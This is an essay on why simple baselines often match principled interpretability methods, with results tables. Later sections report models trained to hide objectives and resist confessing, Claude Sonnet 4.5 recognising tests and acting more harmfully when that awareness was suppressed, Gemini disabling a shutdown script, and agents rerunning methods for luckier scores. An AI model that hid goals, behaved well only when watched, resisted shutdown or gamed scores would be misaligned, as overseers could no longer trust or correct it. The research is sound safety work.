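| Principled method | Argument behind it | Simple baseline | Kind of loss | Later reversal |
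| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrast-consistent search (CCS) | The probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to one | PCA on the same contrast pairs | Most of the gain came from the pairs | Partial: consistency beat PCA by roughly 40 points on three datasets |
| Internal coherence maximization (ICM) | True labels help to predict one another | Bootstrapping with a consistency rule | Near tie at much greater cost | None |
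| Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as detectors | Activations are sparse sums of concepts | Linear probe | Scored worse | Slight: another sparse method led by 0.17 points |
| SAEs for steering | The same directions should control the model | Difference in means, prompting | Scored worse | Partial: selected features passed difference in means, not prompting |
| Attribution-based anomaly detection | An abnormal output has an abnormal cause inside the model | Mahalanobis distance | Tied or scored worse | Yes, on backdoors, by a different method |
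| Activation extrapolation | Quantities are independent until evidence links them | Importance sampling | Scored worse | Open: a later method beat ordinary sampling on random networks |
| Influence functions | Calculus can predict the effect of removing an example | Keyword search, representation similarity | Scored worse at finding facts, better at changing predictions | Partial: a different loss repaired much of the failure |
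| Debate | Refuting a lie is easier than telling one | Majority vote, direct judging | Roughly tied, at greater cost | Partial: one independent critique helped some judges |

No single explanation fits every row. Six are worth testing, and each makes a prediction that some of the cases contradict.

### When the baseline already contains the principle

A baseline can perform about as well as a principled method by doing nearly the same thing. PCA on contrast pairs already favours confidence and consistency, and bootstrapping produces labels that a model can predict from one another.

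That explanation is incomplete, since it implies that the two methods in each comparison should succeed and fail together. CCS and PCA often did, but on the quirky models CCS's performance fell much further than PCA's when researchers trained both on all the questions, and CCS did far better than PCA on activations read at the full stop. The two objectives overlap, and how closely their results agree depends on what else varies in the data.

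This explanation fails completely for influence functions. Keyword search never uses the model, so it can't contain a hidden version of the influence formula.

### When another ingredient does the work

If a method works because of one practical ingredient, that ingredient should help even without the theory behind the method. Contrast pairs helped ordinary logistic regression, and better pooling helped the baselines that competed with SAE probes. Rescaling the gradients accounted for most of TrackStar's effect on predictions, and a single critique accounted for nearly all the gain from judged debate.

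The explanation accounts for gains wrongly credited to the theory. It doesn't explain why methods such as activation extrapolation and steering with SAE features score below their baselines from the start.

### When many things satisfy the objective

If an objective has many solutions besides the intended one, scoring better on it shouldn't reliably improve the results. Three of the cases fit this well. Some CCS probes classified well despite a poor loss, ICM's labels in the failed reruns eventually got worse as the search went on, and newer SAE designs improved reconstruction without significantly improving probing.

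Activation extrapolation and influence functions each estimate a quantity with one correct value, so a wrong answer can't satisfy the definition. Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a rare output, and influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example, which is a single number apart from the randomness of training. Both methods went wrong because of the approximations they used to estimate these quantities.

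### When the principled quantity is hard to estimate

Marks and Tegmark give two versions of the difference-in-means probe. The simple one scores an activation **h** by **w**·**h**, where **w** is the difference between the class averages. The other corrects for the way activations vary within each class, using their covariance matrix Σ:

score = **w**ᵀ Σ⁻¹ **h**.

This is linear discriminant analysis, which dates from 1936. If both classes have the same covariance matrix, it gives the same direction as logistic regression with unlimited data. If the activations in each class are Gaussian, it is also the theoretically optimal linear rule.

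Suppose the activations have 4,000 dimensions and a researcher has 500 labelled examples, half of them positive. Difference in means requires estimating 4,000 numbers. Each is the difference between two averages of 250 examples, so its typical error is √(1/250 + 1/250) ≈ 0.09 standard deviations. The covariance matrix has 4,000 × 4,001/2, or about 8 million, distinct entries. After the researcher subtracts the two class averages, 500 examples can vary in at most 498 independent directions. The estimated variance in the other 3,502 is zero, so the estimated matrix has no inverse.

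Difference in means is noisy too, but its performance degrades gradually. Suppose the dimensions vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 and the true class averages are 4 apart. The errors in all 4,000 coordinates combine to a length of about 5.7, more than the true difference. The estimated direction is then about 55 degrees off, but its AUROC is still about 0.95, compared with 0.998 for the true direction.

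The usual remedy for a matrix without an inverse is to add a constant to its diagonal. In the four-point example from the introduction to probes, Σ also had no inverse, because the points within each class varied only along (1, 2). Adding a tiny constant gives almost exactly the probe's direction, (2, −1), while adding a huge one gives difference in means. Li and colleagues suspected that heavy damping had a similar effect on influence functions.

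*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), includes a case in which an approximation beat an exact calculation. One task is to find the connections inside a model that matter for completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The exact method replaces one connection's value at a time with its value on another input and measures the effect. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all those effects at once. The score measures how far the selected connections are from reproducing the full model's behaviour, so 0 is best. On Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the exact method scored 0.49, attribution patching 0.15 and random selection 0.72. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the exact method may have scored worse because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. On GPT-2, the exact method did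 slightly better than attribution patching, scoring 0.02 against 0.03.

Estimation error doesn't explain every result. Logistic regression doesn't compute a covariance matrix, and it slightly beat difference in means on the quirky models. Activation extrapolation stopped improving as its samples increased, which suggests a wrong assumption rather than noise. A shortage of data also can't explain why SAEs lost to probes on artificial activations, where both had plenty.

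### Simple methods with theory behind them

Psychologists ran into the estimation problem decades ago. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared regression, which fits the best weight for each predictor, with putting the predictors on a common scale and adding them up. One example used graduate students' test scores, college grades and college selectivity to predict how faculty at the University of Oregon would later rate them.

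| Correlation with the outcome | Faculty ratings, Oregon | First-year grades, Illinois | Psychosis or neurosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, predictors | 111, 3 | 90, 10 | 861, 11 |
| Human judges | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Random weights with the right signs | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Equal weights | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Regression, tested on new cases | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Best weights for the full sample | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

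Equal weights won in the two small samples partly because regression fitted noise. Using equal weights also loses little accuracy, since many sensible sets of weights give similar predictions. If X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8, even though the weights are reversed.

Dawes reports that regression needs 15 or 20 observations per predictor before it beats equal weights. The psychiatric sample had 78 per predictor, and regression did better. By the same rule, a regression on 4,000-dimensional activations would need 60,000 to 80,000 examples. This is only a rough guide, because modern probes penalize large weights, which reduces the data they need.

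Equal weights also depended on people having chosen good predictors and knowing whether each was positively or negatively related to the outcome. Dawes writes that the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to ...". In much the same way, researchers choose what to look at when they build contrast pairs, then use PCA or difference in means to do the adding.

Difference in means has more specific support from Marks and Tegmark's editing experiments, where it sometimes beat logistic regression by a wide margin. A score of 100% means that the edit makes Llama 2 treat false statements as true with the same confidence it has in true statements. On the 13B model, directions taken from statements about cities scored 77% with difference in means and 13% with logistic regression. On the 70B model, the scores were close, at 58% and 55%.

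A strong effect on the output doesn't prove that a direction represents truth. On the 13B model, the difference in means between likely and unlikely text had an effect of 70%, even though it used no truth labels. The test statements concerned Spanish vocabulary, where likelihood and truth are closely correlated.

Nora Belrose's proof of the editing theorem in the EleutherAI post uses the fact that a linear readout must point at least slightly towards the difference in means to predict the labels better than a constant guess. Otherwise, its average score is no higher for positives than for negatives. The readout's other components could be anything.

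Only adding the difference in means is certain to raise the model's own readout. For example, suppose the difference in means is (2, 0) and the readout could be (1, 5) or (1, −5). Adding (1, 0) to the activations raises either readout by 1. Adding (0.8, 0.6), which has the same length, raises the first by 3.8 but lowers the second by 2.2.

The post also cites EleutherAI's earlier result that neutralizing this direction is necessary and sufficient to erase all the information a linear method could extract about a binary concept. This explains why CCS and supervised probes dropped to about chance when Fabien Roger removed that direction.

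### When the objective aims at something else

A method aimed at a different target should win when researchers score it on that target. TrackStar, for example, beat keyword search at changing predictions. SAE features likewise steered better when researchers chose them for their effect on the output.

Judged debate is a milder case, since the theory concerns trained debaters and most of the experiments used untrained ones.

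CCS and activation extrapolation can't appeal to this explanation, because the experiments scored both on exactly what their designers wanted to find.

### When the test favours the baseline

Several of the tests were easy, or gave the baseline an advantage it wouldn't have in practice. The name "Bob" revealed the anomalies in the original quirky prompts, and ordinary sampling had already found every target in the experiments on rare outputs.

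If the principled methods lost because the tests were easy, they should do better against the baselines on harder ones. In anomaly detection, this happened on one harder test, the complex backdoor, where functional attribution far outperformed Mahalanobis distance. In unsupervised elicitation, neither approach had an advantage on the harder tests.

### A precedent from image classification

Researchers in domain generalization have faced the same question for longer. They train a model on several kinds of data, such as photos, paintings and cartoons, and want it to do well on a kind it hasn't seen, such as sketches. Many methods are designed to find features that stay the same across the training domains. The simple baseline, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary training on all the data together.

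Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared ordinary training with eight specialized methods on seven datasets. They tried 20 random settings for each method and test domain and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever rule they used to choose the settings.

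Two of the specialized methods have especially clear principles. CORAL matches the average and covariance of the features across domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every domain, in the hope that these features reflect causes and not accidental correlations. The second and third columns below show results on coloured digits, a dataset in which the link between colour and label differs between domains.

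| Accuracy (%) | All seven datasets | Coloured digits | Coloured digits, settings chosen on the test domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 51.8 | 70.2 |

IRM won by nearly 12 points on a dataset that contains the problem it was designed for, but only when the researchers chose its settings using labels from the test domain. Without those labels, they couldn't find the settings that made IRM work. A safety researcher who uses an unsupervised method because labels are missing would have the same problem.

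Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this was due to a larger network, altered copies of the training images and careful tuning, and they note that these might also help competing methods.

Later work has improved on these results without clearly showing that invariance helps. *ERM++* (2023) tuned ordinary training better and beat all the recent specialized methods. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) started from a model that had already learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images. Ordinary training averaged 65.5% accuracy over five datasets, and CORAL averaged 65.0%. Averaging the model's weights during training gave 73.6%, and the best method, which also keeps the model close to its starting point, reached 78.1%.

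The starting model scored 71.5% without further training, so much of the winners' advantage probably came from not damaging it. On images the starting model had matched poorly to their labels, the best scores were only about 57%. Teterwak and colleagues also used each method's recommended settings instead of tuning them all the same way. *ERM++* includes weight averaging in its version of ordinary training, so which side won depends partly on what one counts as the baseline.

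In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) benchmark methods for data that combine several types of input, such as video and sound. They conclude that specialized methods offer only marginal gains over ordinary training, but their results look somewhat better than that. One method, MOOSA, adds training tasks such as predicting one type of input from another. Its average accuracy was higher than that of ordinary training in all ten comparisons with several training domains, by 1 to 8 points. Its largest lead was in diagnosing motor faults, at 78.2% against 69.9%. Another method, MBCD, did very well at recognizing actions in kitchens but came last at diagnosing motor faults.

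The benchmarks may be flawed. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that ordinary training often wins because many test sets don't include the harmful changes in accidental correlations that they are supposed to measure. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that averaging over a mixture of test examples can hide failures on some of them. IRM's result on the coloured digits fits this criticism, but it also shows that a better test set isn't enough if nobody can tune the method.

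### Comparisons that the principled method won

A list of cases where a baseline did well can't show how often baselines do well. Principled methods have won some comparisons outright, most clearly in MIB.

Mueller and colleagues supposed that a model answers a multiple-choice question by working out the position of the right answer and then looking up the letter there. To test this, they ran the model on two questions and copied part of its activations from the second run into the first. If the copied part stores the position, the model should give the first question's letter at the second question's position. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a set of directions to make such swaps work. The other methods used labels to select neurons, principal components or SAE features that would make the swaps work.

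| Swaps with the predicted result (%), average over layers | Answer position, Llama 3.1 | Answer position, Gemma 2 | City's continent, Gemma 2 | Carrying the one, Llama 3.1 | Carrying the one, Gemma 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 77 | 77 | 75 | 54 | 31 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 63 | 66 | 47 | 33 |
| Selected SAE features | 58 | 51 | 64 | 38 | 32 |
| Selected principal components | 53 | 52 | 63 | 37 | 32 |
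| Whole activation | 46 | 44 | 48 | 35 | 29 |

DAS probably won because its objective is almost the same as the test. A probe can be consistent under negation for reasons unrelated to the variable it is meant to find, but a direction is less likely to succeed at swapping answer positions for unrelated reasons. DAS had no advantage where the model may not have used the supposed variable at all, as with carrying the one in Gemma 2.

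The answer-position results also weaken the defence that SAEs find the model's own concepts and lose only because people label different ones. DAS, working on the same kind of activations, found directions that controlled the answer's position, so the model probably used something like that variable. Yet the SAE features captured it less well than ordinary neurons did.

Some later methods have outperformed DAS. The *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition based on MIB, reports substantial improvements from methods that could learn nonlinear relationships as well as linear ones.

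A second win in MIB, by integrated gradients over plain attribution patching, is less secure. Attribution patching with integrated gradients combines gradients from several steps between the two inputs, because a single gradient can misjudge the effect of a large change. Mueller and colleagues rank this version best on average. On their measure of distance from the full model's behaviour, it did better than the plain version in four of eleven combinations of model and task, tied in four and did worse in three. Its lead in the average comes from the "Mary and John" task on Qwen, where it scored 0.02 and the plain version scored 0.15. Without that result, the plain version is slightly ahead.

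These examples cannot establish how often simple baselines win overall. Researchers mostly publish the successes of methods they propose and the failures of methods they criticize, and many comparisons are never published. It is also unclear what to count as one result. IRM could count as one loss on average accuracy, a mixture of wins and losses on seven datasets, or a clear win on coloured digits with ideal settings.

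It would also be hard to label methods as simple or principled. Importance sampling, linear discriminant analysis and Mahalanobis distance came out of statistical theory, but they now count as simple baselines because they worked well enough to become standard. A tally of wins for simple baselines would therefore count some of theory's successes against it.

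## How much weight a good argument should carry against a test result

When a principled method loses to a simple baseline, its designers have to decide whether to drop it, repair it or look for a better test. Interpretability researchers have argued openly about this choice since sparse autoencoders lost to linear probes at detecting concepts. They disagree largely about what tests on today's models can show.

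### Proxy tasks and simple methods

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his team announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They now pick a goal that matters for safety and track progress on a proxy task, a measurable task that stands in for it. A proxy task is good if success at it would make them believe they were closer to the goal. For example, someone who wants to catch models with hidden aims might test whether a method can extract a secret that a model has learned to keep.

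The advice comes partly from the team's slow progress on SAE research. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged new designs by how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given level of sparsity. It treated a smaller error as progress, though nobody knew how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team thinks it would have moved much faster with proxy tasks. It learned more from the test on harmful prompts, which proved one of its predictions wrong.

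They also recommend trying the simplest methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read its written reasoning and saw that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they never had to examine its activations.

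Google DeepMind's team accepts that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could pass a poor test and still miss strategic deception. The team also accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights, though its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarizes Nanda's change of mind as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

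*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post by Yogesh, objects that this approach has two measures of success, understanding a model and improving a chosen metric, and that researchers end up tracking only the metric. It argues that they do the extra work of using activations but compete with people who just write prompts, so projects continue only if they beat prompting, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

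The DeepMind post responds to this objection by arguing that a proxy task can measure understanding. Researchers who think they understand a mechanism can predict what an intervention will do and then try it. That answers the objection in principle, but a score against a baseline is probably easier to compare and publish than a correct prediction about a mechanism, so the worry about incentives remains.

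### The case for deeper understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal that DeepMind's team gave up. An honest model and one that behaves well only to gain trust might give the same answers in every test, so observing a model's behavior may not show which kind it is. Gao compares such tests to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives a partial and sometimes misleading picture. With a proper debugger, a programmer may discover several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI systems to be very different from today's, and thinks that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

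Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding. In 2022, an explanation of one simple behaviour involved more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity using about half a dozen channels and neurons. But those models were trained from scratch to be easier to interpret, so nobody has shown that ordinary models have explanations this simple. He says every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures.

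One commenter replied that full understanding is unattainable. Models absorb a huge amount of detail about the world, and answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that could change the answer. If a well-supported answer is enough, the goal is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. This is a good objection to aiming for complete understanding, but Gao's argument about rival hypotheses requires understanding only the part of the model where the hypotheses differ.

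Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objects to choosing research by its foreseeable impact. He thinks this steers people away from important discoveries, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world. In his view, a contribution is reliably good only if the researcher is trying to do something principled. Rohin Shah, who works with Nanda at DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental, engineering-style work, using the term broadly enough to include much academic science.

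Both appeals to history are selective. People remember Newton and forget the theories that seemed as promising but led nowhere. Incremental work has done best where people could see whether something worked and try again, which may not be possible with an AI system that hides its failures.

Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of safety problems for this reason, and deserves some credit for saying so early. But doubting a whole field doesn't help predict which of its methods will fail. DeepMind's team also still counts several practical successes.

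### When nobody can check the answer

How much a test result should count against a good argument depends mainly on whether a principled method that loses to a simple baseline on questions with known answers is also likely to lose on questions nobody can answer reliably. Researchers designed many of the principled methods for questions of the second kind.

Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in overseeing what a model is thinking without data that isolate the thought. For instance, a model might report what it believes or what it thinks the person believes. These reports differ only when the person is wrong, and if the person doesn't know they are wrong, nobody can supply a label that distinguishes the two.

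Marks had worked on a related problem with a classifier that guessed people's professions partly from their gender. His team found the SAE features related to gender and removed them, without using any gender labels. Someone later showed that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks concluded that the task was easier than he had thought, and became less confident that his method would work on harder ones. He still thinks the argument for the method holds where no data isolates the unwanted concept.

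Another participant in the discussion doubted that this situation would arise often in practice, because people willing to put a lot of effort into interpretability could put the same effort into creating data that separate the two possibilities. This seems right for gender and professions, but less so for questions on which the experts are wrong.

### How far a failure should lower confidence

Suppose the odds are even that a principled method is better than the baseline at the real task, where nobody can check the answers. The method then loses to the baseline on a test with known answers. How much this matters depends on how often a better method would fail the test anyway. If a better method fails 30% of the time and a no-better one fails 80% of the time, the probability that the method is better falls to

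(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.15/0.55 ≈ 27%.

If the failure rates are 50% and 60%, the probability only falls to 45%.

| | Informative test | Weak test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A better method fails | 30% | 50% |
| A no-better method fails | 80% | 60% |
| Probability of "better" after a failure | 27% | 45% |
| Probability of "better" after a success | 78% | 56% |

The last row implies that if defenders of a method discount its failure on a benchmark because the benchmark is unlike the real task, they must also discount any success on it.

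Five or six independent failures on the weak test would lower confidence about as much as one failure on the informative test. But failures on similar datasets with known answers are not independent, so those after the first few may add very little evidence.

A good argument raises the starting probability that a method will work. If that probability is 80% instead of 50%, it is still 60% after one failure on the informative test. Whether 80% is justified depends on how often similar arguments have led to working methods. The cases in which simple baselines did well suggest a lower number, although a list of such cases exaggerates how common they are.

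The reason a method lost to a baseline helps to show how much weight the loss should carry. If the method lost because many features satisfy its objective, removing the labels should make it do worse, since labels would have ruled out the wrong features. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) did worst, and fell behind PCA, when researchers trained it on all the questions, which fits this explanation and makes its failure informative. A loss is much less informative if the method lost only because the baseline had labels that won't be available later. For example, an SAE's loss to a supervised probe is weak evidence about whether the SAE can find concepts that nobody has thought to label.

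### Hiding the answer from the investigator

Researchers can make a test more realistic by hiding the answer from whoever uses the method and revealing it only to whoever scores the result. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and other teams try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025, and three of four teams found the objective. Sparse autoencoders seemed to help, but searching the training data by meaning also worked well.

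Marks took this as evidence against the need for interpretability in general more than against SAEs, because it showed that people could understand training data without looking inside the model better than he had realized. Nanda's team doubts the search would work on a real model, because the players had a dataset in which a small fraction of the documents were obviously suspicious.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the game into a benchmark, *AuditBench*. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing, which produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses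 about its behaviour. It repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and set of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour identified |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
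| The same three techniques, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools used activations. The gain came from the second model's varied prompts, since the same techniques didn't help when the agent had to write its own. SAEs helped little overall. They raised the agent's successes at detecting one model's opposition to AI regulation from 1 in 16 attempts to 8, but two of the prompting tools reached 15.

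The agent couldn't see the answers, so this is better evidence about work without labels than a probing benchmark. It counts against the idea that activation-based methods will take the lead when there are no labels. However, text completion did best on models trained on documents, where it found over 80% of the behaviours, probably because it resembles how those models learned them. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviours from narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

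A newer method that reads activations did better in another version of the auditing game. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. Agents with this tool beat the baselines at finding the cause of the misbehaviour in the model from the 2025 game. They could succeed even without the training data, which keyword and meaning-based searches need. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach (2026) puts their success rate at 12–15%, four to five times that of the baselines. Most attempts still failed, but a method that looks inside the model can evidently beat the baselines under conditions closer to those its defenders had in mind.

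The training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and some contain invented details. For instance, given a text about a dynasty, the model may describe a king the text never mentions. Yogesh argues that such a tool provides neither real understanding nor reliable monitoring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore check important findings in other ways. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it thought the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies. They could confirm this by reading the data, without relying on the descriptions.

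### Tests that models recognize

A test score can mislead if the model knows it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the model took harmful actions in none of 100 staged scenarios that gave it the opportunity, compared with about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 4.5 said more than 80% of the time that it suspected a test.

Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations related to being tested. They took some from SAE features and found others by contrasting pairs of prompts, such as one about an AI having a conversation and one about an AI undergoing a test. When they suppressed these directions, the model mentioned tests less often. The rate of harmful actions rose to 8–9% with the most effective directions but stayed between 0% and 5% with most of them. As a baseline, they steered with ten random SAE features at the same strength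 and saw no harmful actions, so disturbing the model wasn't enough to cause them.

This doesn't mean that Claude would misbehave 8% of the time in real use. Anthropic notes that the steering may have damaged the model's reasoning, or that the directions may also have contained something about ethics. Steering produced harmful actions in only one or a few of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4 without steering. Steering produced none in scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognizing tests but was also a real improvement.

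The experiment gives some support to both Gao and Nanda. Behaviour alone couldn't show whether the model behaved well in general or only when tested, and evidence from inside the model helped. But the researchers got that evidence with ordinary steering, and Nanda's team points out that SAEs did not beat it, despite years of work on finding cleaner directions.

Test awareness is a growing problem. Apollo Research independently tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and couldn't rule out that test awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025). In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Models may also be aware of tests more often than they say. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports signs of awareness in the activations even on tests where the model almost never mentioned it. These signs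 appeared in less than 1% of real conversations, compared with 26% of the time on one coding benchmark, according to Dubach.

If a model can recognize when it is being tested, tests of safety methods become less reliable, as do tests of the model itself. For example, a detector that does well on staged examples of deception may be responding to the staging. This problem affects principled methods and simple baselines alike, so a win or a loss for either is less informative.

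### Letting tests choose the method

Researchers with a good test may not need much of an argument to find a good method. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten measurable problems, including deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and building on whatever scored best. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the problems.

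The agents' best method beat the researchers' best idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck.

An experiment by Chen and colleagues bears more directly on the value of a good argument. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so an expert's starting point made no clear difference once the agents could test and revise many methods. The agents still relied on human ideas, because they began by reading the literature, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy followed the same published approach.

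These results apply only to failures that someone can measure. Agents that improved their scores on a single benchmark didn't find methods that generalized, so people still had to assemble a varied set of benchmarks. When methods are this easy to try, arguments matter less for choosing between them and more for deciding whether the benchmarks measure the right thing.

### What better tests cost

Barez and colleagues list missing baselines as a persistent problem in interpretability research, and suggest comparisons with methods that use only behaviour, with random activations and with single neurons. Nanda's team recommends spending a few days on prompting, steering and probes before trying anything more elaborate. A strong baseline can take much longer to build, and a well-developed one may beat a new idea that nobody has had time to improve. Smith and colleagues allow for this by counting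 a method as promising if it comes close to the baseline while working in a substantially different way.

Ablations, in which researchers remove one component at a time, show where a gain came from. Each one needs at least one more run, and usually several. When Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from sharing results, the agents achieved 17.1% of the possible improvement on sycophancy, down from 23.3%. Removing the literature review lowered the figure from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition had only one run, and the complete system's scores differed by about six points between the two comparisons, so Chen and colleagues call these results suggestive.

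Stating predictions in advance makes it harder to invent an explanation afterwards. Chen and colleagues had their agents describe and justify each method before training, and the system then locked the description. Even so, in 26 of 1,601 cases, an agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Strict plans also leave less room for surprises. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5, finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful while exploring. Nanda's team suggests exploring freely for a fixed period, often about two weeks, and then testing the result on a proxy task. Two weeks may be too short for the kind of understanding Gao wants.

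The most useful tests may be ones designed to break the baseline by removing whatever it depends on, such as labels, telltale words or access to training data, while keeping a known answer for scoring. Such tests take a lot of work to build. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 40,000 documents for a single behaviour in one of their two training methods. Researchers can also easily design a test that only their favourite method can pass, so people who prefer the baseline should have a chance to improve it for the new conditions.

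### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Suppose a developer's case depends on a lie detector whose only support is the theory that true beliefs are consistent under negation. Many features besides truth are also consistent under negation, so we can't tell from the theory which one the detector found. Even a proof helps only if its assumptions hold for the model being used. For example, ARC's theorem about estimating outputs without sampling covers random networks, not trained language models.

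A simple baseline's score alone is not a reason to expect the same score in real use. Suppose a plain behavioural test finds no harmful actions in 100 scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real use, a model that misbehaves 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing (0.97¹⁰⁰). More scenarios would reduce that risk, but they wouldn't have fixed the problem that Sonnet 4.5 recognized most of its test scenarios as tests. The developer would also need evidence that the model behaves the same way when it believes the situation is real.
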